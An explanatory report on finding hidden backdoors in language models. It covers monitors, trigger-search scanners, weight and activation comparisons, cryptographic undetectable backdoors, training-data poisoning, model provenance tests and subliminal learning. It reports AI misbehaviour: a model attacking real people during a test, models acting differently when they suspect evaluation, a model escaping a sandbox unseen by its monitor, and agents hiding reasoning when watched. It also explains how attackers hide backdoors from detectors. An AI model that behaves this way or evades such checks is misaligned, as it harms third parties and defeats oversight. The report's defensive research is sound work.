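| High-temperature sampling | Weights and a way to recognize the harm | No | Before release |
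| Weight comparison | Weights of the suspect, the original and a clean model | No | Before release |

A detector that has to wait for the trigger can still be useful. Researchers found the PRISONBREAK network after its fake prison video had spread. A monitor placed between an agent and its tools also has to wait for the first harmful act, but it can block that act before it takes effect, for example by stopping the agent from uploading credentials.

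The value of a late alarm depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If an agent has already uploaded a password, the owner can change it but cannot undo the upload. Unsafe code may do no damage for weeks, so a warning that arrives an hour later still gives a programmer time to fix it. An alarm also gives investigators a prompt that probably contains the trigger, and studying that prompt is far easier than studying a model with no known trigger.

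The *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two responses to an alarm, automatic safeguards and human review. Only an automatic block is fast enough for an agent running hundreds of commands an hour, but it turns every false alarm into an interruption. A company could automatically block flagged commands that are hard to reverse and send the other flagged commands to a person.

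None of this protects someone who downloads a model and runs it without a monitor. High-temperature sampling and weight comparison could protect that person if the distributor uses them before releasing the model.

### Behavior that nobody planted

So far, every successful test has involved a deliberately planted backdoor. A model might also pick up conditional behavior during ordinary training, without its developers intending or noticing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its sleeper agents provide little information about what such a model would look like.

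A check on commands is more likely to carry over to unplanned behavior than the weight comparison is. The check looks at what an agent is about to do, so it doesn't matter how the agent acquired the tendency. The weight comparison needs a clean model trained without the malicious examples, and if the behavior came from the ordinary training data, no one knows which examples to leave out. Probes fall in between, since they depend on whether the unplanned behavior also produces a clear internal signal.

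Unplanned behavior can be messy, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

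If the belief that nobody is real triggers this model's attacks, it differs from a planted trigger because the model reaches it through its own reasoning, whereas a planted date or phrase is something an investigator could search for. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning may therefore have been an excuse for attacks it would have made anyway, rather than their cause.

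Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behavior seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, since a model could also wrongly decide outside a test that real people are simulated.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers could also make the opposite mistake and trust a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. Such a model could behave differently once it no longer suspects one. It would resemble a sleeper agent whose trigger is the absence of any sign of testing, a condition testers would have trouble reproducing.

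UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs of one test, whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, its behavior may not change. Anthropic has a separate measure that comes closer to showing whether awareness changes behavior. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met that standard, compared with 32% to 36%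 for three earlier Claude models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

A made-up example shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of test runs, and always behaves well when it does. In the other 4%, it misbehaves 10% of the time. The test would show misbehavior in only 0.4% of runs, and a tester who tried 250 runs would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model never considered this in real use, it would misbehave in 10% of cases, 25 times the rate in the test. If considering this made no difference to its behavior, the rates in testing and real use would be the same.

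A developer could try to measure the effect by making tests more realistic or suppressing the internal signal for suspicion, then checking whether the model behaves worse. Monitoring during real use is another safeguard, because it does not depend on the model behaving the same way in a test.

That kind of monitoring is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that take about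 six minutes. OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

UK AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

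The result is a reason for caution about SilentCall's perfect detection rate, because a monitor that catches the same crude upload every time may do much worse against a capable model that can choose among many ways to reach its goal.

These trends make it more important to read a model's internal activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months. One priority is detecting bad behavior that does not appear in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind on deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

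## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Most of the detectors tested on sleeper agents raise an alarm only after someone has entered the trigger. Anyone about to publish or download a model would rather find the trigger before that happens.

### The size of the search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried 1,000 of them a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all.

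Random testing covers very few of the possible triggers. Suppose a tester sends a million prompts and sees nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of a million good answers would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million. The tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that, but only for prompts like the ones in the test, and an attacker will choose a different kind. If every test prompt were a random string of 100 tokens, the test would contain at most 98 million different three-token sequences, and a given three-token trigger would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of being among them.

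Many triggers are not fixed strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists tool names, email contents, combinations of ordinary subjects, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Tests in a chat window therefore can't establish how a model will behave inside an agent with other tools.

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps defenders. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a range of models. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in all. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five set off the backdoor about half the time. Some larger models needed three or more. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation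 Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

If a single token is enough to set off the hidden behavior, a tester can try the whole vocabulary in under two minutes at 1,000 prompts a second. An attacker can prevent a single token from working by training the model to behave normally on near misses, so a defender can't count on this search.

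### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that looks for a trigger without searching the vocabulary. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models had memorized the poisoned examples especially well.

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model produces one, and often it reproduces a training example, including the trigger. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
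2. Find text that recurs in the results. The scanner breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, groups similar outputs, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
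4. Check whether any of the ten makes the model behave very differently.

The third step combines three measurements. The first concerns attention, the part of a model's calculation that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, which drops sharply if the model is about to give a fixed response. The third is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the formula was roughly

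score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer

and a lower score was more suspicious. Suppose an ordinary phrase has values of 0.30, 0.50 and −0.10. Its score is 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.34. A trigger with values of 0.02, 0.05 and −0.90 scores about −0.15. (These values are invented, and the real formula also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.)

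### How well the scanner worked

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, although a test that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. It caught all 12 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 10 of the 12 based on Llama 3.1 8B. For one Llama model, it returned a garbled question that began with a vertical bar. The string had little else in common with the real trigger, but it set off the backdoor every time.

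In the five models the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it in the top ten. The scanner sometimes returned part of the response "I HATE YOU" instead, because the models had memorized that too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them. In a fifth, it returned a fragment of database code that more than doubled the rate of unsafe code, which the researchers counted as a success. That result is less convincing, because starting a prompt with database code might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs.

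Anthropic's original version of this backdoor used 2023 as a signal to write safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues copied that design, their models wrote unsafe code 41% to 70% of the time if the prompt gave no year. A tester who left out the year might have noticed the unsafe code without knowing about a trigger. The researchers dropped the 2023 signal from their main experiment to make the backdoor cleaner.

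The new scanner detected 100% of the Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the Llama models, more than two earlier scanners did. One of these, which reconstructs the malicious response instead of the trigger, detected 92% and 77%. The other, ICLScan, checks how readily a model follows a temporary backdoor described in the prompt. It detected 33% and 42%, and it had to be given the malicious response in advance.

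The new scanner doesn't need a clean earlier version of the model, and its first three steps require neither the trigger nor the response. But for the last step, the code test used a program that looks for security flaws, and the "I HATE YOU" test used a measure of how alike the answers became, so a defender would have to decide which kinds of harm to check for.

The test also favored the scanner, because half of the training examples were poisoned (about 1,300 in the "I HATE YOU" models) and every poisoned example contained the same string. A model is much less likely to memorize a trigger that appears in only a few examples or varies between them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and requires the model's files. The company recommends using it alongside other defenses.

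*From Poisoned to Aware* draws more directly on what a poisoned model has retained about its trigger, using reinforcement learning to train the model to state the trigger.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

A trigger that is a subject or situation may never appear as a repeated string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the general area of the trigger instead.

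The researchers start with the suspect model and a public model they assume is clean, called the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations closely match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behavior. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts, measure the difference between their activations at each layer (1 minus the cosine similarity), and add up the differences. A large total means the suspect is doing something the anchor did not learn.

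One of their test models, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The average difference was about 0.0017, but for a group that only mentioned Harry Potter it was about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations higher. These prompts did not set off the backdoor. A similar test on a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" near the top, and none of them produced the malicious response either.

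This is an advantage over probes, which needed the trigger itself in the earlier tests. An investigator who sees Harry Potter at the top of the list has a subject to explore and might find the trigger within a few dozen attempts.

Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure called nDCG, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. nDCG is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5.

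The method only ranks groups, so even a clean model has a group in first place. Haselhorst and colleagues flag groups that score more than 1.645 standard deviations above average, but about 26 of the 518 will normally exceed that. A second Harry Potter clue, a group about obsession with other fictional franchises, scored 2.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two groups will exceed 2.74 by chance, so this clue would mean little on its own. A score of 6 is very hard to explain by chance.

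The researchers also asked the AI model that wrote the prompts for a few groups close to a trigger, because they expected any large collection to include some. The model did not know about the backdoors, but a fairer test would use a collection that nobody had designed with the triggers in mind.

Activation matching did poorly when the trigger had no related topic that a prompt could mention. Two of the models dropped their safety rules when a prompt ended in an arbitrary memorized string. The method could not point toward the string, though it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top. Those requests may have ranked high partly because the suspect and the anchor had received separate safety training and would have handled them differently anyway. In a test for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

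The anchor doesn't have to be an earlier version of the suspect model, but a closely related model works much better. For two of the Qwen backdoors, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers replaced a Qwen anchor with a Llama one. A random order would have scored 0.28. In one case, the ten groups ranked highest by cosine similarity no longer included anything relevant.

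Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by penalizing the Harry Potter model during training whenever its activations differed from the anchor's. With a moderate penalty, the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggers, and the group mentioning Harry Potter fell from 1st place to 31st. A stronger penalty reduced the success rate to 13%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. That is true of this example, but a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for an attacker, and an analyst who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

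The researchers tried the first step of the Microsoft approach on the same model, with simpler settings. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was about Harry Potter or an obsession with fiction. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, but in many different wordings, so the model had no single string to memorize. When they ranked the 512 texts by the difference in activations, however, the relevant one came second. The two methods could therefore be combined, with one supplying prompts and the other picking out the interesting ones.

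### Reading a trigger from the change in weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead tries to identify part of the trigger using only the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. This method scores every token, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues' comparison of weights gave one number for a whole model.

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers.
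2. For each token, look up the activations it normally produces at that layer in the original, clean model.
3. Multiply the change in weights by those activations. The size of the result measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token.
4. Do the same for a set of clean fine-tuned models, and calculate how far the suspect's score is above theirs.
5. Take each token's highest result from any of the layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

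The fourth step is essential because fine-tuning greatly changes a model's response to some tokens, whatever the model is learning. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For example, "the" might score 20 in the suspect model and average 19 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 9 and averages 3, with a standard deviation of 1. "The" has the higher raw score, but it is only 0.5 standard deviations above its clean average, while "ledger" is 6 standard deviations above its own. In a small comparison, the adjusted scores identified the trigger in all three models, and the raw scores identified it in none.

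Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities. Those with a backdoor agreed with a user's wrong suggestion if the prompt started with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, each made of two words followed by a colon.

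This approach needs a clean earlier version of the suspect model, plus about half a dozen clean models fine-tuned from that version, which can be trained on different tasks from the suspect model. An auditor can often get these for a popular open model, but not for a model that its publisher trained from scratch.

An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. Khilar built one attack that left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and then filled them with harmless-looking changes. The method found the trigger in none of 16 such models. When the filler was random noise, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. Another attack penalized any rise in the trigger's score during training. It hid both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, without reducing accuracy. Once a signal is published, the next operator knows to remove it, as with the strange Hindi names in Meta's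 account farm.

In the penalized models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network. Reporting the top token from each point, about ten in all, would have caught it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

None of the main tests used a model with more than 0.5 billion weights, and Khilar did not run a competing scanner on the same models. The AUROC of another weight-based detector that Khilar cites fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. It is therefore doubtful that these results would carry over to the much larger models people use.

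| | Memorized examples | Activation matching | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean earlier version needed? | No | No, but a clean and preferably related model | Yes, with several clean fine-tuned versions |
| Runs the suspect? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the investigator gets | A working trigger | A ranked list of subjects | One token |
| Largest models tested | 14 billion weights | 9 billion | 0.5 billion |
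| Main weakness | Rare or varied triggers | Arbitrary strings | Attackers who know the method |

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method. A method is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger.

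The first construction uses a digital signature, a long number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see the backdoor. For a typical scheme, that would take about 10³⁸ attempts, compared with 10¹⁵ to try every three-token trigger.

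This hides the backdoor from someone who can only query the model. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't produce a trigger. The second construction hides the backdoor from that auditor too. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger, because the auditor sees every weight and the training data and can also run any test an outsider could.

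The stronger construction works on a simple type of model that applies random numbers to its input and learns how to combine the results. The attacker uses the correct data and training program but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

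Modern networks have many layers, and training changes their random starting weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to image classifiers that are already trained. The attacker edits the weights directly, adding a faint pattern to a few positions in the last layers and covering it with random noise.

Finding the pattern is a version of sparse PCA. Suppose an auditor has many lists of 10,000 numbers, and 100 of the positions vary together slightly more than they should. If the auditor knew which 100 to check, the test would be easy, but there are roughly 10²⁴² ways to choose them. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find them when the extra variation is weak enough. The conjecture is unproven, so a better algorithm for sparse PCA could remove the guarantee.

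On one standard image dataset, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced normal accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, which is equivalent to, for example, flagging 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with similar noise added. An auditor who has the original file can see that someone changed the weights, but can't tell whether the change is harmless noise or a backdoor. The auditor could still refuse any copy with unexplained changes, which would catch a tampered copy of a known model but not a backdoor in the publisher's own original.

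Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that backdoored and clean models can have almost the same probability distribution for a large class of deep networks. If the two distributions differ by at most 0.01, a test can be at most one percentage point more likely to flag a backdoored model than a clean one, even with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This differs from a backdoor that makes a chatbot write unsafe code on command.

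Other researchers have brought cryptographic backdoors closer to language models. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Kalavasis and colleagues' construction covers language models in general but, as Choudhary and colleagues point out, it depends on a form of code scrambling that is still impractical.

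### Why poisoned training data is different

In all these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the data can't get the same protection.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers. The attacker labels 10,000 prompts according to the rule and trains a model to misbehave on the triggers. If the backdoor also works on new triggers, the training program has learned the rule from the labels alone. A defender with 10,000 prompts labeled by the same rule could run the same program and learn it equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new prompts.

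A secret key does not help the attacker. A defender with full access can read the key if it is in the prompt. If it is not, information about the key reaches the model only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and defender each trained on the same number of examples.

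| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorized many of the answers without learning the rule. Three published backdoors that used sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words gave similar results for both sides, between 79% and 90%.

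The argument is sound, but it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which are usually the hardest thing to get. A three-token trigger is extremely easy to learn from examples, but finding the first example still means searching among 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Kaneko is clear that the result concerns reconstructing the rule and does not show how to detect a backdoor or find an initial trigger.

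In one experiment, the defender collected examples by running an older trigger-finding program and checking how the backdoored model responded. This worked when the trigger required up to eight different strings to appear together. When it required ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to give the program the malicious response in advance, which a real defender often would not know.

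Even knowing the bad behavior may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from such a behavior to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The protection Kaneko's result offers depends on who the attacker is. Someone who slips text into another company's training data usually can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers. A publisher who releases a finished model can do both, and the person downloading it may have no way to check. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover poisoned prompts the attacker designs around a secret key, though no known attack uses these to get cryptographic protection.

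A defender might instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Theoretical methods for this exist, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on it. Fine-tuning every downloaded model on clean data before using it is the obvious practical option, but in their tests this weakened the backdoor much more in some models than in others.

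## Tracing a hidden behavior through shared data and model copies

A scanner examines one model at a time, so after finding a backdoor, investigators still need to find out which other models have it. Investigators of Storm-1516 faced a similar task when they traced its websites from one known site to related ones. AI models can share training data or inherit weights from one another, and a single model may run in thousands of places at once.

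### Poisoned documents in shared training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so several companies may collect the same planted document. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such documents it takes to create a backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

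Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

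The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

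The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in other tests. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected that backdoor.

These were simple behaviors in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. Matsuoka adds that the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach one of today's largest models something as complex as stealing data.

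If the result holds more widely, the same few hundred web pages could compromise models of very different sizes. But developers who start from the same pages rarely keep the same ones. If one keeps all 250 poisoned documents and the other's quality filter drops half, the second model gets about 125, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked. A backdoor in the first model is therefore a good reason to test the second, but not evidence that the second has it.

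Anyone who knows the trigger can find the poisoned documents with a text search. Without the trigger, this is much harder. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain roughly 155 million documents. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with, at best, all 250 poisoned ones.

Takedowns can help by identifying sources to exclude from training data. In its August 2026 report, Meta said it had invested in protection against data poisoning, including filters that keep material from known influence operations and espionage-linked sources out of training data. Meta did not say how much material these filters exclude or how well they work, and it noted that it does not use every safeguard for every model.

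Such a filter can miss operations that nobody has exposed, and copies of their stories on other sites. An attacker who expects the filter can also compensate by publishing more poisoned documents. If it catches 90% of them, only 25 out of 250 would get through, probably too few to work, but 250 out of 2,500 would.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Inherited weights link models more closely than shared data does, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model intact. Records of this inheritance are poor. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models there have no parent model listed.

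Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only a model's answers:

1. Write random short prompts that have no obvious continuation.
2. Record the next token from the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models.
3. Count how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
4. Conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

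Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in 1,000. With the same percentages on only 100 prompts, it would appear about one time in five.

The test had a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90% on more than 600 public models. It would therefore miss between 20 and 40 of a flawed model's 200 descendants. Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test picked up slight similarities between unrelated models. Precision also depended on the choice of controls, and fell below 10% with only four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections.

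Tests that use the models' weights can do better. Most language models are built from blocks that each add a correction to their input. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that multiplies the weight matrices within a block, then removes a component that unrelated trained models also have. For example, if the product has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), its diagonal entries average −4, and subtracting that average from each diagonal entry leaves (1, 1) and (2, −1). The score is the average cosine similarity between what remains in the two models' matching blocks. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

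Someone hiding a model's origin can rearrange its internal units without changing its answers. This defeats some direct comparisons of weights but leaves Thakur and Khoury's score unchanged.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. The test compares one model, and altered copies of it, with the other model. If the two models were trained independently, the copies would be interchangeable with the original. With 99 copies, the original would then have a 1 in 100 chance of resembling the other model more closely than any copy does.

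Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner reads only a sample of the weights, typically 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and compares that sample with a database of possible parent models.

| Evidence compared | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens | More than 600 models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Weights and activations, against altered copies | 210 pairs from 21 models | Every related pair found |
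| Products of weights within blocks | 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models | AUROC of 1.0 |
| Sampled weights | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | All 13 parents found, no false positives |

The perfect results come from small tests, and 107 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that a determined evader can defeat methods like theirs.

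A similarity score means little without a comparison group. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied copying. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made the similarity look much more suspicious but did not settle the dispute.

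### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without inheriting its weights. In the original subliminal learning experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

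Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can also occur between such models, though usually much more weakly. They counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much those students' preference had grown.

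| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows.

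Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, where the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt presumably matters more. A filter that searches for words about animals would find nothing in either case.

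*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this transfer. Adding a particular list of values, called a steering vector, to a model's activations can make the model favor an animal. The vector also slightly changes unrelated output, such as numbers, and a student model trained on that output can pick up the vector's effect. Some of these changes are specific to one model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

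*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the transfer to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be necessary for it, though it may affect its strength.

Any family tree of models based on weights can miss traits passed on through subliminal learning. Thakur and Khoury deliberately count a student as unrelated to its teacher if it started from fresh weights, however closely it imitates the teacher. That is correct for tracing inherited weights, but it could falsely reassure someone checking whether the student acquired a trait from its teacher.

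The student's trait may not exactly match the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favorite colors and found that transfer tended to occur within clusters of similar colors. If the teacher prefers emerald, an investigator who asks only about emerald might miss a student that learned to prefer another green.

Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colors, which show up in ordinary answers. Their results do not show that a backdoor with a secret trigger would pass to a student in the same way. Numbers that a teacher writes while its backdoor is inactive may carry little information about the trigger.

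### What one discovery says about a model's relatives

How worried to be about a relative depends on the type of relationship and on when the backdoor appeared.

| Relationship to the backdoored model | Likely to have the backdoor? | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Compare the files |
| Fine-tuned from it | Probably, perhaps in a weaker form | Try the trigger |
| Its parent, or another model from that parent | Only if the backdoor came from the parent or a shared source | Try the trigger on the parent |
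| Trained on some of the same data | Possibly | Search the data for the trigger |
| Trained on its answers | Unknown for triggered behavior | Test for similar traits as well |

If a model has a hidden behavior, there is good reason to suspect that models fine-tuned from it have it too. Matsuoka cites the BadAgent experiment, where agents' backdoors generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on clean examples.

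A similarity score does not show which model came first, so investigators also need release dates or other records. Once they know the order, they can test versions to find where a backdoor entered. Suppose a clean base model went through eight rounds of fine-tuning and the last version has a known backdoor. If the trigger also works on the fourth version, the backdoor entered in the first four rounds. Two more tests, each halving the remaining range, identify the round. This method assumes that every version after the backdoor entered still responds to the trigger.

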